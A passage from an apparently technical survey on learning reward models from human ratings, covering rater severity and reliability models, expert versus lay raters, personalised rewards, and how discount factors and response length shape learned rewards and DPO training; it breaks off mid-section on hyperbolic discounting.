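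A reward model can separate rater severity from quality even when no two raters score the same conversation. The raters in the table scored different conversations, but each scored some with repetition and some without, and the model assumes that repetition changes the reward by the same amount in every conversation. If the reward is linear, the data separate severity from quality as long as no combination of features reveals which rater scored a sequence. A large neural network may find such a combination in the text, so it is safer to include sequences that several raters score.

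### Thresholds for each rater

For grades, the usual psychometric choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separately to human raters and to language models acting as raters. With a return in place of each output's own quality, it becomes

$$\log\frac{P_j(\text{grade}=k+1)}{P_j(\text{grade}=k)}=R_\theta(\tau)-\rho_j-\zeta_{jk}.$$

The adjacent-categories logit model describes the odds between neighbouring grades, whereas the ordered logit model describes the odds of exceeding a threshold. Under the first model, if a return lies 0.5 above the threshold between two grades, a rater with zero severity is 1.65 times as likely to give the higher grade as the lower one. For a rater with a severity of 1, the ratio is 0.61.

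The thresholds $\zeta_{jk}$ can be common to all raters or specific to each. A rater whose thresholds lie far apart mostly uses the middle of the scale. If thresholds are rater-specific, each rater's thresholds must average zero, because otherwise shifting them all by the same amount would be indistinguishable from changing that rater's severity. The same gradient steps that train the reward model can also fit the severities and thresholds, but rater-specific thresholds need many ratings per person.

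Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this kind of model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries, which OpenAI had published with its summarisation work. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. Correcting for these differences in severity changed the ranking of the summarising systems. But the researchers fitted the model to each system separately, so differences in where each fit placed its zero point may explain part of the change.

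### Noise and reliability

Raters also differ in how consistently they choose. In a comparison, rater $j$ can have a consistency $\beta_j$:

$$P_j(A\succ B)=g\big(\beta_j(R_A-R_B)\big).$$

Rater $j$'s choices have logistic noise with scale $1/\beta_j$. If output A's reward is 2 higher than output B's, a rater with $\beta_j=1$ prefers A 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_j=0.25$ only 62%. A rater with $\beta_j=0$ guesses, and one with a negative $\beta_j$ tends to pick the worse output. Each comparison's gradient is multiplied by $\beta_j$, so the choices of inconsistent raters have less effect on the learned reward.

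Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit this model by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and maximising the likelihood given those estimates. Their hidden quantities turn each logistic term into a quadratic one, so the algorithm can solve for the consistencies and the rewards in turn, holding the other fixed. Every round raises the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

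Doubling all rewards and halving all consistencies leaves the likelihood unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the rewards. Reversing the sign of both also leaves it unchanged, so an analyst can't tell from the data alone which end of the scale is good and has to assume that most raters are honest. If nobody else compares a rater's sequences and they share no features with other sequences, the analyst can estimate only the product of the rater's consistency and the reward difference.

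The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces is older, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left little to correct. The method scored 69.59% on a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, compared with 68.04% for plain Bradley–Terry. The benefit was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data until spammers made up 44% of the workers. Plain Bradley–Terry got substantially worse, while models that estimate each rater's consistency lost little accuracy.

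A noise level fits raters who struggle with close calls, because their errors disappear when one output is clearly better. It fits less well for raters who sometimes click without looking. The older Crowd-BT model instead assumes that each rater makes a Bradley–Terry choice, then reports it faithfully with a fixed probability and otherwise reverses it. If that probability is 0.8, the rater picks the better output at most 80% of the time, however large its lead. Crowd-BT did slightly better on the reading passages, at 70.02%.

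For grades, Dawid and Skene's model of 1979 assumes that each sequence has a true grade that nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entries are the probabilities of reporting grade $\ell$ when the true grade is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of sequences with true grade $k$ and rater $j$ reported $\ell_{ij}$ for sequence $i$, the probability that its true grade is $k$ is

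$$p_i(k)\propto \pi_k\prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\ell_{ij}}.$$

Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time call a conversation bad, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it good. If good and bad conversations are equally common, the odds that this one is good are (0.4/0.6)² × (0.95/0.05), or about 8.4 to 1, even though most of the raters called it bad.

EM alternates between computing these probabilities and re-estimating each confusion matrix from them until the likelihood converges. To learn a reward at the same time, the analyst replaces $\pi_k$ with the probability of grade $k$ given the sequence's return, and trains the reward model on $p_i(k)$ in each round. *$R^2$LR* (2026) uses a related scheme for scores that a vision-language model gives to edited images. It estimates how likely each score is to be informative, corrects informative scores with a confusion matrix, and treats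 the rest as guesses.

Dawid and Skene's model needs several raters on the same sequences. With two possible grades and two raters, the data contain three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns. With three raters, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two automatic classifiers and used 400 human labels to constrain the fit.

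*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting in simulated votes with some adversarial annotators, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate without them. As Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Dawid–Skene has no term for difficulty, so a good rater who gets hard cases can look unreliable.

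### Students judging translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an early test, in machine translation, of how raters' reliability affects a learned reward. The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen students graded the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the pairs, with a "no preference" option. A quarter of the material appeared twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves.

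They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Between raters | Within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Grades, raw | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Grades, normalised per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Normalised grades, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Normalising grades means subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This is reasonable here because every pair of raters had judged some of the same material. Normalising improved the grades, which suggests that raters disagreed partly because they used the scale differently. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. The difference in self-agreement between grades and comparisons was not statistically significant.

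Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the normalised, averaged grades by regression and another on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They compared each model's scores with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on grades and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons (more negative is better). Keeping only the consistent raters changed the first to −0.23 and left the second at −0.13.

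Reinforcement learning with the grade-based reward raised the translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1. The comparison-based reward raised it to 27.8, and using the human scores directly, with no reward model to extend them to new translations, raised it to 27.5. Filtering the raters made no further difference to BLEU, even though it had nearly doubled their agreement, perhaps because averaging over 16 people had already removed much of the noise. It's also hard to tell how much the human ratings contributed, because 80% of the reward models' training batches contained other translations with automatic scores, added to prevent overfitting.

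*HelpSteer2-Preference* later found ratings and comparisons about equally useful for a much larger reward model, so the advantage of grades in 2018 does not hold in general. The case for correcting each rater's scale has become stronger. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from a finished reward model with output $\hat r$ and predicts rater $j$'s score as $a_j\hat r+b_j$. Each slope and offset is a compromise between the rater's own estimate and the population average, with weight

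$$\omega_j=\frac{\text{variance between raters}}{\text{variance between raters}+\text{sampling variance of rater } j\text{'s estimate}}$$

on the rater's own. With invented figures, suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters and single scores have a noise of 20 points. After 4 ratings a person's own offset gets a weight of 0.5, and after 36 ratings 0.9.

On PRISM, a dataset of scores from 0 to 100 given by 1,394 people, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one scale for everybody, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person and 23.3 with a compromise between the two. Most of the gain came from the offsets for each person, and some of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs, so much of the improvement comes from accounting for how generously each person scores. The correction doesn't retrain the reward model, so it doesn't remove any rater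 severity that the model has already learned to treat as a difference in quality.

All these methods assume that a rater's habits stay constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets severity and consistency change during rating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for shifts caused by raters' working conditions.

### A grade as a share of the population

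Raters need no parameters of their own if the aim is to learn what a population prefers and each rater is a random draw from it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, read a graded comparison as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer output A. A label of "slightly better" might stand for 0.75 and "same" for 0.5. Their one assumption is that the label $Z$ is unbiased:

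$$\mathbb E[Z\mid A,B]=P(A\succ B).$$

Individual raters' labels may be far from the true share, as long as they average to it. Training then uses $Z$ as a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss.

Under this condition, coarse and fine labels give any reward model the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward. Finer labels help when data is limited because they can have lower variance. If 80% of people prefer A, a label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. A label that takes the value 1 with probability 0.6 and the value 0.5 otherwise has the same mean but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that unbiased graded labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise, compared with yes-or-no labels. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the error on new data, but the theorem doesn't quantify any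 reduction.

Unbiasedness is a strong assumption, because the strength of a preference differs from the share of the population that holds it. If everybody finds A slightly better, the share preferring A is 1, but the labels average 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what percentage each label stands for. That would make the labels comparable, but annotators would have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

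Liu and colleagues could not test this in their experiments because they used no human graders. They computed the population shares with a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model and drew labels that satisfied the condition by construction. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, five times each. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
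|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Moving from two levels to exact shares improved results by at most 0.5 points on held-out pairs from the training source. The results support the theory where its assumption holds, but the experiments are more like training a small model to imitate a large one than learning from a crowd.

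A second experiment replaced part of the data with ties. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the Gemma model's loss against the exact shares fell from 6.48 to 0.60, while its RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%. The Llama model's accuracy barely changed. Ties seem to help more by keeping the rewards from growing too far apart than by improving the ordering.

### Experts and lay raters

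Experts usually agree with one another more than lay people do. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people to judge a chatbot's replies to people in distress. The raters looked at whether the replies soothed the person, reframed the problem or endorsed the person's view of events. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers trained in graduate writing programmes and 516 general readers compare literary passages by people and AI systems.

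| Judgement | Agreement among experts | Agreement among lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Closeness to an author's style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The first three rows use weighted kappa for experts and an intraclass correlation for lay raters, so only the large gaps between them are informative. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, likewise found experts more consistent than crowdworkers, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58 over 21 questions. Language models may be a better cheap substitute for experts than crowdworkers are. Across 14 papers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured an average alpha of 0.20 between crowdworkers and the human coders, and 0.33 between language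 models and the same coders.

In the study by Chi and colleagues, a majority vote of lay raters found just 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. Adding more lay raters would make up for noisier ratings, but not for endorsements that most of them miss.

The literary study shows that low agreement can also hide a real preference. For passages that AI systems wrote from a prompt alone, the odds ratios for writing quality imply that trained writers chose the AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If both groups gave equally many judgements, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit would predict 42%, which matches neither group. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI text, trained writers with a probability of 58% and general readers with a probability of 70%.

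Reliability parameters could make matters worse in such a case. They measure agreement with the fitted consensus, and general readers would dominate that consensus if they gave most of the judgements. The trained writers could then get a negative consistency, which is meant for saboteurs. A developer who wants expert judgement has to build that preference into the model, for instance by fixing the experts' consistency in advance or anchoring the fit with their labels.

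### One reward or several

Pooling evaluations across raters reduces noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the average of $m$ annotators' choices is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with a variance proportional to $1/m$. One person's evaluations are few and, as the students' grades showed, noisy. A generator that has to behave the same way for everybody also needs a single objective.

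The case for separate rewards is that pooling groups with opposite preferences makes them look indifferent, which leaves users worse off. If half of users value a detailed answer at 10 and a brief one at 0, and the other half the reverse, either answer has an average value of 5. With a reward for each group, every user could get the answer they value at 10.

Which case is stronger depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence about facts, and raters whose views have their own authority. Removing people who disagree makes sense for the first purpose, and averaging makes sense for the second. For the third, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn, and modelling it with a noise parameter would treat it as error.

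Separate rewards for groups only help if the groups differ in what they want. On PRISM, Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained people's slopes and offsets. Only gender had a reliable effect, on the offset, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. Demographic groups are therefore a poor replacement for individual scales. But this result doesn't show whether the groups prefer different answers, because slopes and offsets only describe how people use the scale. As long as the slopes are positive, the predicted order of answers is the same for every rater, and accuracy on pairs in Raj's test was 68.34% both before and after the correction.

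Raters who rank outputs in different orders need different reward parameters, such as $\theta_j=\theta+\delta_j$ for person $j$, with a regularisation penalty on the size of $\delta_j$. All ratings help estimate the shared part $\theta$, and $\delta_j$ moves away from zero only as person $j$'s ratings accumulate. A user who has not rated anything gets the shared reward.

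## Discounting over time steps

Raters can also differ in how they weigh earlier and later time steps. One user forgives two early misunderstandings because the conversation ended with a good appointment, while another has lost patience by the third turn. This difference is usually described with a discount factor $\gamma$. The same symbol also denotes the discount factor assumed in the likelihood and the one set in reinforcement learning, and these three values can differ.

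### The rater's gamma, the analyst's and the optimiser's

A rater who gives later steps less weight has an unobserved discount factor $\gamma_{\text{rater}}$. To compute the likelihood, the analyst sums step rewards into returns using an assumed discount factor $\gamma_{\text{fit}}$. A reinforcement learning algorithm later trains a generator to maximise the return computed from the learned reward with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$.

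Designers often choose $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, explain that values close to 1 make the algorithm's updates very noisy, which makes training slow and unstable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call it a weakness of current algorithms that they need a lower discount factor than the task has. They suspect that learning works best when all three values are equal, but describe this advice as speculative.

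### Gamma inside the comparison likelihood

With discounting, the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

$$P(A\succ B)=g\Big(\sum_t\gamma_{\text{fit}}^{\,t}\,r_\theta(s^A_t,a^A_t)-\sum_t\gamma_{\text{fit}}^{\,t}\,r_\theta(s^B_t,a^B_t)\Big).$$

Suppose clip A has step rewards 0, 0 and 3, and clip B has 2, 0 and 0. A has the larger total, but its reward comes two steps later than B's.

| $\gamma_{\text{fit}}$ | Return of A | Return of B | Probability of preferring A | Last reward of A that fits a 73% preference |
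|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 2 | 0.48 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.22 | 12 |

The last column shows the reverse calculation, from choice rates to rewards. If people choose A 73% of the time, A's return must exceed B's by 1. With B's reward held at 2, the reward for A's last step must be $3/\gamma_{\text{fit}}^2$. If the raters do not discount but the analyst assumes $\gamma_{\text{fit}} = 0.5$, the learned reward is therefore 12 instead of the true 3. Both discount factors fit these comparisons perfectly, so the wrong assumption does not lower the likelihood.

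The mistake matters once the learned reward is used elsewhere. Suppose a generator can produce either one event like the one at the end of A or five events like the one at the start of B. Without discounting, the true returns are 3 and 10, but the learned returns are 12 and 10, so the generator chooses the worse option. Also setting $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ to 0.5 corrects the return of clip A, but the same kind of event at the first step would still add 12 to the return.

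The opposite mistake is also possible. If raters discount at 0.5, they choose A 22% of the time, and an analyst who assumes $\gamma_{\text{fit}}=1$ infers that A's last step is worth only 0.75. Whether that is an error depends on why the raters discount, which can't be determined from their comparisons alone. If they want results early, the generator should respect that preference, but if their attention fades towards the end of a clip, they would want the designer to correct for it.

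A low $\gamma_{\text{fit}}$ also makes late rewards harder to estimate. Any sampling error in the difference between returns is multiplied by $1/\gamma_{\text{fit}}^2$ in the estimated reward for A's last step, which is a factor of 4 when $\gamma_{\text{fit}} = 0.5$. In a neural network, the gradient for the reward at step $t$ is proportional to $\gamma_{\text{fit}}^{\,t}$, so late steps hardly affect training.

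### Estimating gamma along with the reward

The evaluations can reveal $\gamma_{\text{rater}}$ if the same event happens at different times. Suppose raters compare clips in which an appointment is confirmed with clips of equal length in which nothing happens. They prefer the confirmation 95% of the time when it comes at the first step and 87% when it comes at the third. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.90. Their ratio, 0.65, is $\gamma^2$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.80 and a confirmation is worth 2.94 more than an empty step. Software can adjust $\gamma$ and $\theta$ together by gradient steps, or fit the reward at several values of $\gamma$ and keep the value that best predicts held-out comparisons.

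One kind of comparison may not be enough to identify the discount factor $\gamma$, even with unlimited data. A clip with step rewards 0, 3 and −3 has the return $3\gamma-3\gamma^2$, which is 0.48 at both $\gamma=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.8$. Raters with either value would prefer it to an empty clip 62% of the time. Comparisons in which the same rewards occur at other steps would distinguish the two values.

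A flexible reward model creates a harder problem if it can tell how much time has passed. It can then replace each step reward $r$ by

$$r'_t=\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{rater}}}{\gamma_{\text{fit}}}\right)^{t}r_t,$$

which gives every sequence the same return as before. Any positive $\gamma_{\text{fit}}$ then fits equally well. A language model always knows its position, because the text so far is part of the situation $s_t$. If raters don't discount and the analyst assumes 0.98, the model has to make the reward at token 100 about 7.5 times too large. Regularisation may discourage such steep changes, and the software would then appear to find a best $\gamma$. But that value would partly reflect the penalty on the parameters and not only the raters' choices.

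Knox and colleagues treat two pairs of reward and discount factor as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies. They prove that single-step clips cannot identify the pair under the usual model, because the only weight in the return is $\gamma^0=1$. This result applies to most reward models for language, which treat a complete response as one step. Single-step clips are enough under their alternative model, in which raters judge how far each action falls short of the best one.

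### What published methods assume

Christiano and colleagues sum the step rewards in a clip without discounting. In a footnote, they interpret this as assuming that people don't care when things happen within the clip, and they say that explicit discounting, or inferring each person's discount function, would also be reasonable. Consistent with this assumption, they told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, without mentioning order.

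The same researchers did discount when they trained the generators, with a $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ of 0.995 for the simulated robots and 0.99 for the Atari games. Discounting makes little difference within a clip. In a 25-step Atari clip, the last step has 79% of the weight of the first at 0.99. But the agent also has to plan beyond the length of a clip, and an event one minute away, or about 900 steps, has a weight of roughly 0.0001. Comparisons of clips lasting less than two seconds contain almost no evidence about which discount factor to use, so the researchers' settings determined how much the agent valued later rewards.

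Methods for graded clips differ on whether to discount. White and colleagues discount the return inside the likelihood, while the follow-up by Rose and colleagues uses an undiscounted sum. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, also uses an undiscounted sum, although it takes its model of grades from White and colleagues. Kharyal and colleagues use a discount factor fixed in advance for both the fit and the later training. Their loss depends only on the order of returns, so a moderate error in $\gamma$ may do no harm. In the example, A ranks above B for every $\gamma$ above 0.82.

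Recent work on comparisons often includes the discount in the likelihood by default. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), in which raters also explain their choices, defines the return as the discounted sum of rewards. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same in its theoretical analysis, but adds a bonus at each step for how varied the optimal policy's choices are.

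Knox and colleagues are sceptical of fixing $\gamma_{\text{fit}}$ below 1 by hand, because psychologists and economists have found that people do not normally discount by a constant factor per step. They make an exception for people trained to do so, for instance in finance. So for clips of a few seconds, the undiscounted sum seems the safer default, unless the data contain the same events at enough different times to estimate a better weighting of the time steps.

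### When only the last token has a reward

The usual reward model for language gives a reward only at the last token, so at $\gamma=1$ the return equals the response's score and length has no direct effect on it. With a lower $\gamma$, a response of $T$ tokens with score $v$ has the return $\gamma^{T-1}v$, which shrinks with every extra token.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this effect to shorten the reasoning of language models. Their reward comes from an automatic check, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is simply the probability $p$ of a correct answer. With discounting, for $\gamma$ close to 1, it is approximately

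$$p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big),$$

where $L$ is the average length of the correct answers. Accuracy dominates this expression as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and length decides between equally accurate generators.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the generators being compared. For example, one generator might solve 90% of problems using 1,000 tokens each, while another solves 70% using 500 tokens each.

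| $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ | 90% correct, 1,000 tokens | 70% correct, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

When the discount factor is below about 0.9995, the less accurate generator has the higher return. Ayoub and colleagues prove that any finite set of generators has a critical discount factor below 1. When the discount factor is above this value, the best generator is always one with the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate generators, the shortest correct answers. The same holds for any finite collection of problems, but the critical value may be extremely close to 1 if a slightly less accurate generator gives much shorter answers.

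In their experiments, discounting substantially shortened answers to math problems while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only reasoning tokens, so discounting gave no incentive to skip formatting or shorten the final answer. They also generated more answers during discounted training, because shorter answers would otherwise have reduced the total training data.

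Discounting is riskier with a reward learned from comparisons, because the zero of its scores is arbitrary and the scores can easily all be negative. A response with a score of −15 has a discounted return of −9.1 after 500 tokens and −5.5 after 1,000 at $\gamma=0.999$, so the generator would get a higher return by making bad answers longer. A designer would have to shift the scores to be positive before discounting, and the size of the shift determines how strongly length affects the return.

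The obvious alternative to discounting is a penalty per token. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty as equivalent to discounting, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. Discounting leaves the reward for a wrong answer at zero, whatever its length, whereas a penalty makes long failures worse than short ones. Suppose a hard problem takes 500 tokens and the model solves it one time in ten. With a penalty of 0.001 per token and no discounting, trying has an expected return of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so giving up at once is better. With $\gamma=0.999$ and no penalty, trying has an expected return of 0.06 and giving up has a return of zero. *Concise Reasoning* also describes a drawback of discounting, which is that rewards far in the future lose influence and the model plans less far ahead.

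### Sums, averages and length

If every step has its own reward, length affects the return even without a penalty. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) gives an example with two responses, one of 5 tokens and one of 15, where every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so the longer response has the higher return although none of its tokens is better.

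The paper proposes dividing each sum by the response's length and multiplying it by the average length of the responses being compared, which is 10 here. Both returns are then 10. Discounting falls between the plain sum and this normalized sum, because it limits how much the later tokens can add.

| Return | 5 tokens | 15 tokens | Probability of preferring the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 15 | above 0.999 |
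| Discounted, $\gamma=0.9$ | 4.10 | 7.94 | 0.98 |
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.5$ | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Scaled average | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

A sum of per-token rewards can favour long or short outputs, depending on the sign of the rewards. A reward of −1 per token favours the shorter response as strongly as +1 favours the longer one. When responses in the data differ in length, maximum likelihood can fit the sign to the raters' preferences. But if many raters prefer long answers, the model can fit that preference by giving a small positive reward to every token, including filler.

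Averaging removes this option, but it sometimes also hides a real difference in length. Suppose two conversations end without an appointment, one after six turns and the other after twelve, and each turn has a reward of −0.5. Their sums are −3 and −6, so a model based on sums predicts that users prefer the shorter one 95% of the time. Both averages are −0.5, so a model based on averages predicts no preference. Averaging can also penalise useful additions. A response with step rewards 2, 2 and 2 has an average of 2, and adding a fourth step with reward 1 lowers the average to 1.75, although the total rises from 6 to 7.

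Comparisons of average rewards can't show whether a typical step has a positive or negative reward, because adding 1 to every step reward raises both averages equally. This becomes a problem when the generator later maximises a sum of these rewards. Depending on the constant added to each step reward, the generator could ramble or stop as soon as possible, even though the learned reward fits the evaluations equally well in both cases.

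Plain sums have this weakness too if all clips have the same length. Knox and colleagues describe a grid task where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A reward of +1 per step would fit comparisons of equally long clips just as well, but the best policy would then be to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments with tasks that can end early, the usual model performed very badly until they added a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences.

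Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all their tasks the same length. When a robot fell over, for example, the episode continued with a penalty. They fixed the length because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task that didn't come from human feedback. When the length is fixed, adding a constant to every undiscounted step reward doesn't change which policy is best. A chatbot's own output determines when its response ends, so its designers can't use this remedy.

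Training the generator can also introduce a length effect, even if the reward ignores length. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) examines GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the training loss averages over all tokens, longer answers carry more weight. With correct answers of 200 tokens and wrong ones of 600, the push away from wrong answers gets three times as much weight as the push towards correct ones. Averaging within each answer first removes this imbalance, but gives a ten-token answer as much influence as a thousand-token one. If answers grow longer during training, a designer therefore can't conclude that the raters or the reward model prefer long answers.

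### Giving early tokens more weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the reward for each token is

$$r_\theta(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the response so far, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a copy from before training. A token has a positive reward if training has made it more probable. The generator is not fixed here, because it is also the reward model. But the return is a true sum over tokens, so DPO allows a test of time weights that a single score for the whole response does not.

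Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, multiply each token's reward by $\gamma^t$. Ordinary DPO is the case $\gamma=1$. They tried several values of $\gamma$ on three language models, and 0.98 worked best. At that value, the weight halves every 34 tokens, and the first 100 tokens have 87% of the total weight of an infinitely long response. Nearly all tested values below 1 beat ordinary DPO, while values slightly above 1 did worse.

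The table shows results for models trained on their own responses. A reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. In both benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, and the figures are win rates, in percent, against a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with decay | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with decay |
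|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 47.6 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 53.3 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 62.3 |

Human evaluators also preferred the model trained with decay. Four people compared the two Gemma models' answers to 200 prompts per benchmark. Counting ties as half a win, the model trained with decay won 67% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard.

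The gain from decay probably doesn't come only from limiting the advantage of long responses. SamPO, which controls for length but weights tokens equally over time, scored 55.2 on both benchmarks with Gemma, compared with 59.7 and 66.4 with decay.

The shape of the decay matters as well. On Gemma, giving full weight to the first part of the response and none to the rest scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.4 on Arena-Hard. A linear decline scored 54.5 and 59.4. Both were only slightly better than DPO. Weights of $1/t^{\gamma}$, which fall quickly at first and then very slowly, scored 57.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but 71.2 on Arena-Hard, the best Arena-Hard result. The model trained with these weights gave answers on Arena-Hard that were 14% longer than with exponential decay. So the experiments support giving early tokens more weight, but not specifically the exponential form.

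Shao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and a response has $H$ steps, they bound the loss relative to the best policy by

$$2(H-m)R+2m^2DR,\qquad m=\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the total weight of all steps and $D$ measures how far the trained policy's choices differ from the best policy's. Lowering $\gamma$ raises the first term, because the training ignores late rewards, and lowers the second, because errors accumulate over fewer steps. For a fixed $D$, the bound is smallest at $m=1/(2D)$. With $H=100$ and $D=0.01$, that means a total weight of 50 and a $\gamma$ slightly above 0.98, close to the value that worked best. But the bound is then $150R$, when no policy could lose more than $200R$ anyway, so it says very little about the actual loss. And if $D$ is below $1/(2H)$, the bound favours no discounting at all.

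Cutting responses short is a cruder way to emphasise their beginning. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (*Shallow Preference Signals*, 2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on shortened responses, starting from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. On one dataset, RewardBench accuracy was 75.85% after training on full responses, 75.88% with the first half of each, 76.35% with the first 40% and 69.92% with the first quarter. The first three figures differ by less than the benchmark's sampling error. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 65.96% with full responses to 72.16% with the first half, then fell to 62.44% with the first third.

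In many pairs, the beginnings of the responses are evidently enough to predict which one people prefer, but this doesn't mean people ignore the rest. A response that starts with a misunderstanding will usually also end badly, so the second half may add little information about the choice even if the rater read it carefully. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. For example, a proof whose only mistake is in its last line looks the same as a correct proof if only the first half is kept.

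The success of $\gamma=0.98$ has a similar explanation that doesn't involve the raters. Shao and colleagues found that models become more certain of their next token later in a response, with probabilities of up to 0.9 for late tokens. Training can therefore change more near the beginning, and a better beginning leads to a better continuation. On this view, 0.98 is a good setting for training, and its success isn't evidence about $\gamma_{\text{rater}}$. An experimenter could measure the raters' own weights by moving the same good or bad sentence to different places in a response and seeing how often the preference changes.

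### Hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every extra step of delay. Studies of human choice fit better with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at step $t$ the weight

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

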